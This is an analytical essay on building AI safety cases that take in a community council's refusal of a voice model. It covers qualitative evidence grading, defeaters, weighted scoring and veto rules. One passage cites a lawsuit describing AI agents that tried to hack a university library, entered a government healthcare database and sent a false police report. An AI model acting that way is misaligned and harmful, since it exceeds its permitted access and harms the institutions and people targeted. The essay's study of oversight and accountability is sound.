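Lewin, Glenton and colleagues (2015), in *Using Qualitative Evidence in Decision Making for Health and Social Interventions*, describe GRADE-CERQual, a method they began developing in 2010 for a panel writing a World Health Organization guideline. Reviewers start with high confidence in a finding and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns about how researchers did the studies, how relevant the studies are, how well the finding fits the data, or how much data there is.

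One example comes from a review of health programmes that rely on lay workers. Six studies from five countries reported that these workers valued incentives such as bicycles and uniforms, and the reviewers had moderate confidence in that finding. Only two studies, both from Africa and with little detail, reported that some unpaid workers strongly wanted regular pay, so the reviewers had low confidence in that finding. The low rating reflects the limited evidence and does not mean that the workers were content without pay.

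Lewin and colleagues designed CERQual for findings that combine several studies, and they rule out using it to appraise a single study. Applying it to one council is therefore an adaptation, which suits only the council's account of how the harm happens. In *Well-being of health workers providing maternal and newborn care*, a recent application of CERQual, two reviewers graded their concern about each component as "none or very minor", "minor", "moderate" or "serious". An assessment of the council's account on that scale might look like this.

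| Component | Concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Minor | The developer's staff were in the room during the demonstration |
| Relevance | Minor | The council saw an early version of the model |
| Coherence | Moderate | One member doubts that the broadcast caused the dispute |
| Adequacy of data | Moderate | The council described only one past case, though in some detail |

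CERQual has no formula for the overall rating. Reviewers could defend either moderate or low confidence here, and an auditor would learn more from their reasons than from the label. The reasons also suggest what to do next, such as asking the council whether it knows of other cases.

The council's refusal needs no such rating. The council is the body with the mandate, not a sample from a larger population of councils, so reviewers need not worry, as they do with small amounts of data, that other people might have given different accounts. "Low confidence" in the refusal could only mean doubt about whether the council refused, which an auditor could settle by checking the minutes.

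Lewin and colleagues also warn reviewers not to hide disagreement or use vague wording to make a finding look more coherent. The developer would do the first by leaving out the relatives abroad, and the second by replacing "breaks the authority" with "may affect traditions", which nobody could dispute or act on.

### Grading the developer's own numbers

Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed a notation for uncertain figures, NUSAP, named after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Guidance from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) includes an example that grades pedigree from 0 to 4 on four criteria. *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues, 2005) reports from four case studies that NUSAP also works for assumptions.

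In the voice model's record, the developer found a failure rate of 12 in 200, or 6%. Suppose it also expects 100,000 conversations a year and assumes that one in 1,000 will touch on ceremonies. It would then expect the model to produce ceremonial speech about six times a year:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.06 = 6

The two inputs have very different pedigrees.

| Criterion | Failure rate of 6% | One conversation in 1,000 |
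|---|---|---|
| How closely the measure matches what the developer wants to know | 2: staff wrote the requests | 1: the figure comes from an assistant in another language |
| Empirical basis | 3: direct measurement, small sample | 1: educated guess |
| Rigour of the method | 2: acceptable, but without consensus on its reliability | 1: preliminary |
| Validation | 0: none | 0: none |
| Total | 7 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

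With only 200 requests, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%, which would mean three to ten occurrences a year. If the share of conversations about ceremonies could be from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the result would range from 0.6 to 60 occurrences a year. The estimate of that share has the weaker pedigree and also contributes more of the uncertainty. PBL recommends plotting pedigree against contribution to uncertainty to find the weakest parts of a calculation.

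Raters may disagree about pedigree too. Engineers might give the staff-written requests a 3 for how well they represent real use, while elders might give them a 1 because speakers would ask differently. PBL's "kite diagrams" show the range from the lowest to the highest grade, which an average of 2 would hide. The total has a similar weakness, because a decent sample can make up for a complete lack of validation. A safety case should therefore show each grade separately.

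PBL's example criteria would be unfair to oral knowledge because they measure rigour by the norms of established disciplines. But PBL allows different criteria for different kinds of information, so a council and a developer could agree on criteria such as first-hand experience and the number of witnesses. Even without such an agreement, NUSAP is useful for the developer's figures, which might otherwise look more reliable than the council's words only because they are numbers.

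### Doubts that stay attached to the argument

A well-documented finding has no effect on a safety case unless somebody connects it to a claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter way of writing safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which makes this connection through defeaters. A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain the procedure:

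1. A developer or reviewer attaches a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "there's something missing here".
2. Until someone has investigated the doubt, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim.
3. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the argument stands. If it confirms the defeater, the developer must change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt.
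4. The defeater stays on file with its answer, for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim might be false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater identifies a gap in the inference.

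Suppose the developer argues that releasing the voice model would cause no unacceptable harm because the model does not insult people, give dangerous medical advice or imitate living speakers. The relational harm undercuts this inference, since all three statements could be true and the release could still cause a harm that is not on the list. The report about the greeting would rebut any claim that the model uses only everyday speech. If the staff who wrote the 200 test requests barely knew the language, that would undermine the test.

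The developer can't easily dismiss the council's finding as a residual doubt. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), it would have to show that the likelihood of having misjudged the doubt, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold. The council gave no probability, and the loss has no agreed unit. The developer could supply estimates, but it should then sign them as its own. Otherwise it has to refute the finding or change the model, which it is trying to do by retraining.

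A developer can get a higher numerical confidence score by leaving the finding out. In one of the two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, an analyst multiplies the confidence levels of the supporting claims to get the confidence in the top claim. Three claims at 98% give 94%. Adding a fourth claim at 80%, that the model will not produce ceremonial speech, would reduce the result to 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that removing part of an argument raises the score. They answer that the remaining claims would no longer prove the top claim, and that a reviewer should notice this when checking the logic. But the reviewer can notice it only if someone has recorded that the list of harms is incomplete.

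High scores are hard to reach in any case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a claim that rested on seven parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. They recommend bringing in outsiders to look for defeaters, and an elders' council could fill that role if the developer paid for its time. They also propose using a panel of language models to estimate probabilities, partly because others could reproduce the results. However, such a panel would have no mandate to speak for the community.

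### Two patterns for social and ethical claims

Assurance 2.0 does not specify which harms a safety case should cover. Two reusable safety case templates from the University of York, known as argument patterns, include social and ethical harm.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument pattern on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respect for autonomy. Transparency supports all four. The top claim is that using the system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject it.

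To argue that a hazard is under control, the pattern requires the developer to establish its kind, likelihood and severity. The council's finding describes the kind of hazard and explains why the hazard is grave, but gives no likelihood. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure and manage hazards that are not physical.

The part on autonomy requires that people have the information and opportunity to agree or opt out. If that is not feasible, Porter and colleagues would let trusted regulators consent on people's behalf. That would be a poor substitute here, because a national regulator has no authority over who may speak at ceremonies, and the developer has already shown that it can ask the council.

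The part on justice rules out one group bearing only risks and calls for compensation when people exposed to a risk get little benefit. The elders already speak the language, so the model offers them little. But compensation works only if something can make up for the loss, and the council has already ruled out the most obvious benefit.

If the developer alone decided whether an objection was reasonable, it could dismiss the council's objection by declaring it unreasonable. Porter and colleagues want a mixed team of specialists and affected people, or their representatives, to adjust the proposal until everyone can endorse it. They warn against letting the richest and most powerful parties dominate.

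*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts this ethical argument at the top of the safety case, above arguments about the system in its setting and about the AI model. For the voice model, the levels could connect like this.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Releasing the model does not break the authority by which speakers pass on knowledge |
| System | The assistant declines requests for ceremonial speech and refers people to the elders |
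| Model | The training data contains no ceremonies, and the council's testers cannot get the model to produce the opening words |

A reviewer could trace a failed test at the bottom of the table to the harm at the top. In a safety case that covered only the model, the same failure might look like a minor fault in a greeting. Both patterns still need testing in practice, since Porter and colleagues illustrate theirs with an imaginary robot taxi service and Habli and colleagues use separate examples for different parts of theirs.

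### Where each judgment enters the argument

| Kind of judgment | Place in the argument | Content for the voice model | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual report | Evidence for a hazard | A request for a greeting can produce ceremonial speech | Repeating the requests |
| Relational harm | Defeater of a claim | The developer's list of harms is incomplete | Changing the model, or showing that the harm would not happen |
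| Value judgment | Acceptance criterion | Help with learning the language does not justify the loss | A decision by whoever sets the criterion |
| Refusal | Condition on release | The developer may release the model only if the council agrees | The council's agreement |

Recording the council's refusal as a defeater would invite the developer to refute it as if it were a factual mistake. Making the council's agreement a condition would instead add a supporting claim to the safety case, "the council has agreed". In Assurance 2.0, a claim holds only if all its supporting claims do, so better test results elsewhere could not make up for a missing agreement. Whether the developer has to include the condition depends on the council's standing.

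### The three tests, line by line

An auditor can ask whether an outsider can trace each line in the record to a source, check the procedure behind it, and see what would change it.

| Line | Source | Check on the procedure | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Attendance lists, with one name withheld | A reviewer confirms the tenth person's attendance | Proof that someone on the list was absent |
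| Mandate | The assembly's written decision | The assembly's rules and minutes | A later decision by the assembly |
| Information | The documents and a recording of the demonstration | The adviser confirms that the developer answered the council's questions | An important fact that the developer withheld |
| Procedure | The secretary's notes | Someone who knows the custom compares it with the notes | Evidence that a member could not speak freely |
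| Finding | A recording and text in the original language | Members approved it after the secretary read it aloud | A new decision by the council |
| Reasons | Partly public, partly in the annex | A reviewer whom the council accepts reads the annex | New evidence about the dispute after the broadcast |
| Dissent | The dissenters' own statements | The dissenters approved the wording | A change of mind, which would alter this line but not the finding |
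| Scope | The approved text | The same approval as for the finding | A request that the council consider other uses |
| Conditions for revision | The approved text | The council chooses the testers | A new decision by the council |
| Developer's answer | Test results and scripts | Outsiders with access to the model rerun the test | Results after retraining; nothing stated about the release |

Most lines pass, but the conditions for revision must also specify what test result the council would accept, because no number of attempts could prove that the model will never produce the opening words. If testers made 300 varied requests without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate for such requests was below about 1%. The council should decide in advance whether that is good enough.

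The developer's answer fails the third test, because an outsider can't tell what would change the decision to release. The council has stated its conditions much more clearly than the developer has. An auditor who examined only the community's side of the record would miss this.

### What the council may keep private

The annex might identify who received the opening words and from whom, and the council may have a duty not to publish that. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). Under these, a community owns the information about itself, controls how others use it, can see it wherever it is, and preferably holds it physically. The later CARE principles include a similar right to control data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes CARE as a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules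 where they exist.

These principles conflict with an auditor's wish to see every source. A sealed annex could satisfy much of both:

1. The council keeps the annex and publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
2. The council names several people who may read the annex under its rules. The developer or a regulator chooses one of them and may reject anyone with a conflict of interest.
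3. The reviewer reads the annex where the council keeps it and publishes answers to agreed questions, such as whether it supports the public reasons and whether anything in it contradicts them.
4. The developer receives the answers but not the annex.

This weakens the audit, because outsiders have to trust the reviewer. In a community of 4,000 speakers, anyone allowed to read the annex probably knows the council's members. A second reviewer from a neighbouring people with similar customs might help. The fingerprint would reveal later changes, but not whether the annex was originally accurate.

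Developers need similar trust to keep their own secrets. A safety case about biological weapons could hardly publish the most dangerous test questions, so its readers rely on testers who have seen them. An auditor who accepts this has little reason to reject a council's annex on principle. If the council lets nobody read the annex, the auditor should mark the further reasons as unverified, but the public reasons and the refusal would still stand.

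The record is also data about the community. ELOKA, an Arctic data service, lists twelve narrower principles under the four CARE headings, and one of the twelve concerns future use, so the developer and the council should agree that nobody will train a model on recordings of the meetings. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance also wants CARE to apply to data that others collected earlier, which would include the 40 hours from the radio archive.

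### A complete record of a mistaken judgment

A record can pass every test even though the judgment in it is wrong. The broadcast may have had nothing to do with the families' dispute, and listeners may have no trouble telling a phone from an elder. A developer could also fill in every line about a community without acting on any of it. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, which highlighted the risk that safety cases become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety.

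Technical evidence has the same limitation, since testers can document a bad test thoroughly. But a good record makes a mistake easier to find. Because the council gave the broadcast as a reason, a historian could interview the two families. If the record said only that "elders expressed concern", the historian wouldn't know whom to interview. The auditor's conclusion should be equally specific, stating that the council followed its procedure and gave these reasons, but that the predicted harm remains unproven.

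The refusal could also be faulty if the council lacked the authority to refuse, misunderstood the model or silenced some of its members. The lines on mandate, information, procedure and dissent would help an auditor find these problems, but they would not reveal pressure that nobody was willing to mention.

### What a diagram can change

Safety engineers often draw an argument as a diagram with a short statement in each box. An engineer might enter the council's finding as "Synthetic speech reduces trust in elders (moderate)". But the council described authority as breaking, which is not a matter of degree, and said it breaks because nobody had given the machine the words. A developer could respond to the engineer's version with a publicity campaign to raise trust in elders, which would not address the harm.

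Translation into English can also change the meaning. If the council's word for "gave" also implies a debt to the giver, the English version leaves out that debt. UMass' *Indigenous Data Governance* quotes CARE's principle of authority to control, which includes deciding how Indigenous peoples and their knowledge are "represented and identified within data". The council should therefore approve both the translated finding and the text in the diagram. A bilingual speaker who has not seen the original could translate the diagram's text back into the council's language, and the members could say whether it is what they meant. If they still disagree with the developer about the wording, the recording of their own words should take precedence.

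A community could also help design the structure of the argument. Porter and colleagues fix most of the structure in advance and ask affected people to help fill it in and revise it. Other researchers build the structure with affected people from the start. Their approach would probably distort the council's reasoning less, but reviewers would have to learn a new structure for every community.

Even a careful diagram will omit some of what happened at the meetings, such as who deferred to whom and what the elders left unsaid. But if the developer avoided this distortion by putting the full testimony only in an appendix, no claim in the argument would depend on the testimony, and a reviewer could mark the case as complete without answering the council.

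## Who may object, and how an objection changes the release decision

US nuclear regulators use distance to decide whose risk to count. Koessler and colleagues report that one limit covers individuals within 1 mile of a power plant, and another covers the whole population within 50 miles. They think limits for general-purpose AI models may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

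Developers can't reliably list the affected people in advance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opened a lawsuit against five AI companies in November. It describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. No developer would have thought to consult the library's readers beforehand.

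If everyone a model might affect could block its release, no developer could release one. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide who may object and how much an objection can change the decision.

### Four grounds for standing

A legal right is the most dependable ground for an objection, because a court can enforce it whatever the developer thinks. But lawmakers decide which losses count. The four nonprofits behind the November lawsuit want to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. An advocacy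 group with employees may therefore get into court more easily than elders who have lost their authority but no money.

Under a severity test, the more people stand to lose, the stronger their claim to be heard, whether or not lawmakers anticipated the loss. Deciding which losses a release causes is difficult. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit that covers only first-order effects, which include harm to users and harm by malicious actors but not harm to workers displaced by AI. Under such a limit, the developer of the voice model could argue that the elders' loss is excluded because it comes from how listeners react to synthetic ceremonial speech. The strength of a claim also depends on whether the developer measures total harm or harm per person. A community of 4,000 speakers will rarely have the largest total loss, but its members may lose the most per person.

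People who contributed data or knowledge have a claim over what a developer makes from it. The council's claim rests on whose words were recorded, so it holds even though the ceremonies made up only 40 of the voice model's 600 hours of recordings. But speakers whose recordings taught a model to pronounce their language have no special say over its knowledge of chemistry. Contribution is also too broad a ground for objecting, because almost everyone who has written anything online has contributed to some model. It is too narrow as well, because a people whose language no model supports has contributed nothing and would have no claim, even if its children switch to a language that the models do support.

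People selected at random need not have suffered or contributed anything. Their standing comes from every citizen having had the same chance of a seat. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes four citizens' panels in the London borough of Camden that compared ways of dealing with a shortage of kidneys for transplant. Each panel had twelve men and women from varied backgrounds, with no prior knowledge of the subject, who worked over a few weeks alongside a separate process for experts. Some policies ranked clearly higher than others despite wide disagreement. A regulator could draw a similar panel by lot to consider how much risk from AI a country should tolerate. Like a survey, it would probably miss a small community. In a country of five million people, an assembly of 100 would have about a 92% chance of including no one from a language community of 4,000.

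### Rival spokespeople, tactical objections and people nobody asked

| Ground | If rivals claim to speak for the same people | If someone objects for tactical reasons | If nobody thought to ask a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right | A court can decide between them, slowly | Lawsuits are expensive, but a rich opponent can sue to cause delay | The community has no case if the law doesn't recognise its loss |
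| Severity of exposure | Everyone affected can speak, so nobody speaks for all | People gain by exaggerating | The developer finds the community only if it looks for the harm |
| Contribution | Archives, families and descendants may all claim one recording | People could supply data to obtain a say | Training records would reveal the community, if the developer kept them |
| Random selection | Members speak for themselves | Nobody can arrange to have a seat | A small community will probably have no member |

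Suppose an association of language learners in the capital welcomes the voice model and claims to speak for the language. The council's mandate covers only ceremonies, and the association can speak for its members about learning, so both may be right. If they claimed authority over the same matter, as Anishinaabe governments do over Canada's nuclear repository, the developer should not just pick whichever body agrees with it. It could go ahead with the parts of the release that neither body disputes and hold back the rest until the community settles the question.

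A developer may also suspect that an objection is a bargaining move. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) addresses a similar suspicion in structured interviews about policy. It advises interviewers who suspect that a participant is adjusting answers to influence the result to allow it, ask for the reasons, and document them as fully as possible. The developer of the voice model could likewise check the council's reasons without judging its sincerity, because a council that wants better terms may still be right that the model speaks the opening words of a ceremony.

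None of the four grounds helps people who never hear about a release. A developer can publish the languages, places and sources of knowledge that a model covers, and accept objections both before and after release. This would help only if a late objection could still have an effect, such as making the developer switch off a feature.

Different grounds for objecting also justify different powers. Exposure to a harm is enough to justify giving a community a hearing, even if thousands of other groups are exposed too. A community's control over its own ceremonies is a reason to let it stop an AI system from reciting them, but not to let it stop the same system from translating a weather report.

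### A weight in a score

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for choosing between options when objectives conflict. In the standard version, as Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains to UK officials, analysts score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

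V = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃

Here v is a score, usually from 0 to 100, and w is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. Ziosi and colleagues mention similar weighted sums as one way to combine several AI risks into an overall judgment.

Suppose the developer of the voice model compares two options. Under Option A, it releases the speech feature now. Under Option B, it releases only the text functions and withholds speech until the council agrees. The scores are invented.

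| Criterion | Option A | Option B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to learners | 90 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Safety from misuse | 80 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Relationship with the community | 0 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With the first weights, Option B wins by 72 to 69:

A = 0.50 × 90 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 0 = 69

B = 0.50 × 60 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 90 = 72

With the second weights, Option A wins by 73.5 to 70.5. To find where the result switches, let the community's weight be w, keep misuse at 0.30 and give benefit the remaining 0.70 − w. Then

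A − B = 30 × (0.70 − w) − 90 × w = 21 − 120w

which is zero when w is 0.175. No test result or testimony differs between the two calculations. An analyst who moves a twentieth of the total weight from the community to the learners reverses the decision, and a reader who sees only "73.5 to 70.5" would not know that the council had refused.

The Government Analysis Function rejects weights based only on how important a criterion sounds. It says participants should instead weigh the "swing" from the worst to the best level of each criterion, which makes the choice of weights more visible. Here, misuse has no swing because both options score 80. The only remaining question is whether 30 more points of benefit are worth 90 points of damage to the relationship. The council has already answered it by finding that no help with learning the language is worth the loss. Choosing a weight below 0.175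 therefore overrules the council, even though the choice may look technical.

Much therefore depends on who chooses the weights. Government Analysis Function separates "decision stakeholders", whose preferences enter the calculation, from subject matter experts, who advise on how well the options perform and should not express preferences in that role. A developer could invite the elders as experts on ceremonies and so exclude their judgment about what the ceremonies are worth. Facilitators are also supposed to challenge views that seem unduly biased by asking how they relate to strategic objectives. That may be reasonable in a government department with a duty to the public, but in a company it would mean testing the elders' values against the company's plans.

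### How both sides can bend a score

A weighted score gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the council thought Option A deserved 30 for the relationship, an honest score would make A win by 75 to 72 under the first weights, but a score of 0 would make B win.

The developer can change the result by adding an option that nobody wants. In a quick method called direct rating, the worst option on each criterion scores 0 and the best scores 100. Leaving out misuse, Option A would then have 100 for benefit and 0 for the relationship, and Option B the reverse. With weights of 0.45 for benefit and 0.55 for the relationship, B wins by 55 to 45. Now suppose the developer adds Option X, which publishes the whole model for anyone to copy. It has the same benefit as A but does twice as much damage to the relationship. Option X becomes the new zero, and A rises to 50 on the relationship without having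 changed:

A = 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 50 = 72.5

B = 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 100 = 55

The reversal is a mistake because the relationship scale now covers twice the damage and should carry more weight. With corrected weights of about 0.29 and 0.71, B again scores higher, 71 to 64.5. An auditor should therefore check whether the participants set the weights again after anyone added an option.

The weighted sum can also fail when nobody is manipulating it. It is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. An elder might say that a fluent machine is worth having as long as the elders decide who may speak at ceremonies, and worth nothing otherwise. The value of fluency then depends on whether the elders keep that authority, so no fixed weight can represent the elder's view. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners to take notice when a participant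 answers "it depends", because the answer may indicate this kind of dependence between criteria.

Under UK policy, officials can't use multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to settle decisions about public spending. They may use it to narrow a long list of options, but must then use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. This procedure would not help the council, because cost-benefit analysis requires putting a price on the elders' authority.

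### Maps instead of a single total

Multicriteria mapping uses the same arithmetic but does not add everyone's answers together. Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, tested it on genetically modified oilseed rape at the height of the British dispute over modified food. Twelve people from industry, government, universities and campaign groups compared six farming strategies. They added 18 strategies of their own and chose 117 criteria. Different weights explained only part of their disagreement. They differed more over which issues to consider and how to frame them, so a developer that invites a community to weight a finished list of criteria has already decided much of what is in dispute.

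Participants give each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score and explain both. The results show how the ranking changes from one perspective to another. The STEPS Centre, a research centre that promotes the method, says numbers should be "servants not masters". EJOLT, an environmental justice project, makes a similar distinction in a review of three participatory methods, only one of which aims to calculate a ranking.

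The method also lets participants record judgments they refuse to trade off. Coburn and colleagues separate criteria, which participants score and weight, from principles, under which an option is either acceptable or unacceptable. An option that fails even one principle appears as "ruled out", whatever its scores on the criteria. A principle can also apply only below a certain level of performance, so a participant might refuse any option that seriously damages public health but trade off smaller health effects against cost.

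A map for the voice model might show Option A ranked first from the perspective of learners abroad and ruled out from the council's. This is more accurate than a total of 69, and the council's refusal would be hard to hide. But somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and the map contains no rule for choosing between the two perspectives.

### A trigger, a condition and a veto

The developer could treat an objection as a trigger for further review, as Koessler and colleagues suggest for risk thresholds. Crossing a threshold might require a company to run more tests with outside parties, or to inform its board or a regulator, which could have the power to block the release. An objection could require the same steps. Because a review burdens the developer much less than a cancelled release, it can accept objections from almost anyone who describes a harm that its safety case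 does not cover.

A review may also produce an option that was missing from the first comparison. The developer of the voice model plans to delete the 40 hours of ceremonies and retrain. If the retrained model, Option C, scored 85 for benefit, 80 for safety from misuse and 70 for the relationship, it would come first under both sets of weights, with 80.5 and 81.25. It would come first whenever the community's weight was between about 0.05 and 0.39, so the exact weight would hardly matter. The score of 70 is a guess until the council's testers have tried the model.

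If an objection only triggers a review, the developer can hold the review and then proceed as planned. A deadline, an outside reviewer and a written answer to each reason for the objection would make this harder to do unnoticed, but not impossible.

A condition on release states in advance what must be true before the developer may release the model. For the voice model, the condition might be that the council's testers make 300 varied requests without hearing ceremonial speech. The present model, which failed 12 of 200 requests, would have practically no chance of passing. A retrained model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% about 74% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the 1% model would pass after about 20 tries on average, so the parties should also limit the number of attempts.

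The council gains nothing by exaggerating here, because the outcome depends on what the model does. But a condition protects only against harm that the people who wrote it foresaw. The model might pass the test and still offend by imitating a dead elder's voice.

With a veto, the developer may not release the feature without the council's agreement. A condition that reads only "the council agrees" is therefore also a veto. In Option C, the agreed condition would permit the release if the retrained model passed the test, even if the council no longer trusted the developer. A veto would let the council block that release.

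| Rule | Option A: release now | Option C: retrain, then release | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in a score | Beats B if the community's weight is below 0.175 | Wins over a wide range of weights | Whoever sets the weights |
| Trigger | Waits for the review, then may go ahead | May emerge from the review | The developer |
| Condition | Blocked by the test | Allowed if it passes | The council's testers, under agreed rules |
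| Veto | Blocked by the refusal | Allowed if the council agrees | The council |

The council's authority over ceremonies justifies a veto on any feature meant to speak ceremonial words. For a model that might speak them by accident, a condition on release seems fairer than a veto, since the council has no authority over everyday speech and its finding is about a machine that can speak those words. The case for a veto is stronger if the test can't detect a serious part of the harm.

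### Rights as limits on trade-offs

A veto makes sense only if some losses should not be traded off against gains. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that individual rights work like trumps, because a benefit to society as a whole is not normally enough to justify overriding them. Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), meaning that they limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals and are not themselves goals to maximise. A developer following this approach would first remove every option that violates a right, then choose the remaining option with the highest total score.

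Coburn and colleagues acknowledge that many economists consider such absolute judgments irrational. They reply that a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow, and nobody calls that irrational. They add that even committed utilitarians would usually concede that no amount of profit could justify torturing children.

The dictionary comparison shows that a strict order of priorities can be consistent, but it doesn't help much with uncertainty. If avoiding ceremonial speech had absolute priority, the developer could never release any voice model in the language, since even 300 successful tests leave a possible failure rate of up to about 1%. The developer earlier estimated 100 conversations about ceremonies a year, so that rate could mean one failure annually. Someone has to decide what chance of violating a right is small enough.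 The council can do this without giving up the right, for instance by accepting the 300-request test, but it would then be accepting a numerical limit on the failure rate.

Each additional community with a veto over the whole model also makes a release less likely. Suppose a developer needs the agreement of 20 language communities, each with an independent 90% chance of agreeing. If every community can stop the whole model, the chance of a release is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each can stop only the feature in its own language, about 18 of the 20 features will probably go ahead. A developer can therefore grant a veto much more easily when it covers only what its holder has a claim over. This restriction also reduces the pressure that one community can put on the others.

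Nozick treated rights as side constraints, but left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A developer should be slow to use such an exception for a language model, because Option A is only five points better than Option C on a scale of help for learners.

### When the harm could reach everyone

Frontier safety cases are mostly about catastrophes, and the four rules fit these less well. The developer of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon can't show the most dangerous test results to a village assembly. In some British national security cases, a special advocate with security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but generally may not discuss the case with that person afterwards. A community could choose a similar representative to report whether the developer had tested what the community was worried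 about, though its members would have to trust the answer.

Withholding a model can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, but releasing it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected death toll from the attack is 10,000, and a three-month review would mean 2,500 deaths that the model could have helped prevent. The review is worth the delay if it halves the risk, which prevents 5,000 expected deaths, but not if it removes only a tenth of the risk, which prevents 1,000. Expected deaths are a crude basis for such a decision, but a rule that always treats waiting as safe leaves out the harm to patients, who have not agreed to the delay.

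A trigger with a deadline suits this problem better than an open-ended veto. The parties must then agree what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The developer gains by stalling if it may then release the model, and the objector gains by stalling if it may not. Withholding the model seems the better default where the possible catastrophe is far larger than the harm from waiting, although the deaths of patients during the delay are just as irreversible.

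The council can agree to a change in its own ceremonies, but neither a council nor a national government can accept the risk of a pandemic on behalf of people abroad. If a community refuses to bear that risk, no developer can exempt it from the pandemic, so respecting the refusal would mean stopping the release for everyone. The plaintiffs in California are in effect asking for the power to stop a release for everyone when they ask one court to halt development at five companies.

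In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This requirement is weaker than universal consent, which would make driving almost impossible. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from roads. To meet Hansson's requirement, a developer would have to show how people other than its customers benefit, and an objection from any of them would be relevant evidence.

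Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. For catastrophic risks, this view is right but incomplete. A regulator can see secret evidence and answers to an elected government, but it doesn't answer to the people in other countries who would share the risk. Only an agreement between governments could begin to change that.

### Should communities only choose the threshold?

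Under one proposal, communities would use qualitative judgments to help choose the numerical limit, and engineers would then measure whether a model meets it. Those judgments would not affect the measurement or change the limit once the results were known.

This separation makes sense because a limit on deaths is meaningful only if the estimate compared with it counts deaths alone. If analysts raised the estimate because a community was angry, nobody could tell how many deaths they expected, and a developer could likewise lower it because the public was enthusiastic. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit lets companies divide their safety work consistently between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

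The separation also brings values into the choice of limit, where they make the most difference. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of regulatory limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a factor of 100,000. Whoever chooses a limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much a company should spend on safety, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. People without technical training can contribute to all three decisions.

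The 300-request test for the voice model shows that this can work well, because the council chooses the limit and nobody has to convert authority into points.

A numerical limit restricts only what somebody measures. The council's concern happened to have a countable sign, the opening words of a ceremony. If the elders had said instead that young people were losing the habit of asking permission, there would have been no failure rate to limit. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators and companies should not neglect discrimination or societal disruption just because these harms are hard to measure, but that someone must first develop suitable metrics. Until then, a community could help set the limit on deaths from a cyberattack while the harm it came to report stayed out of the safety case.

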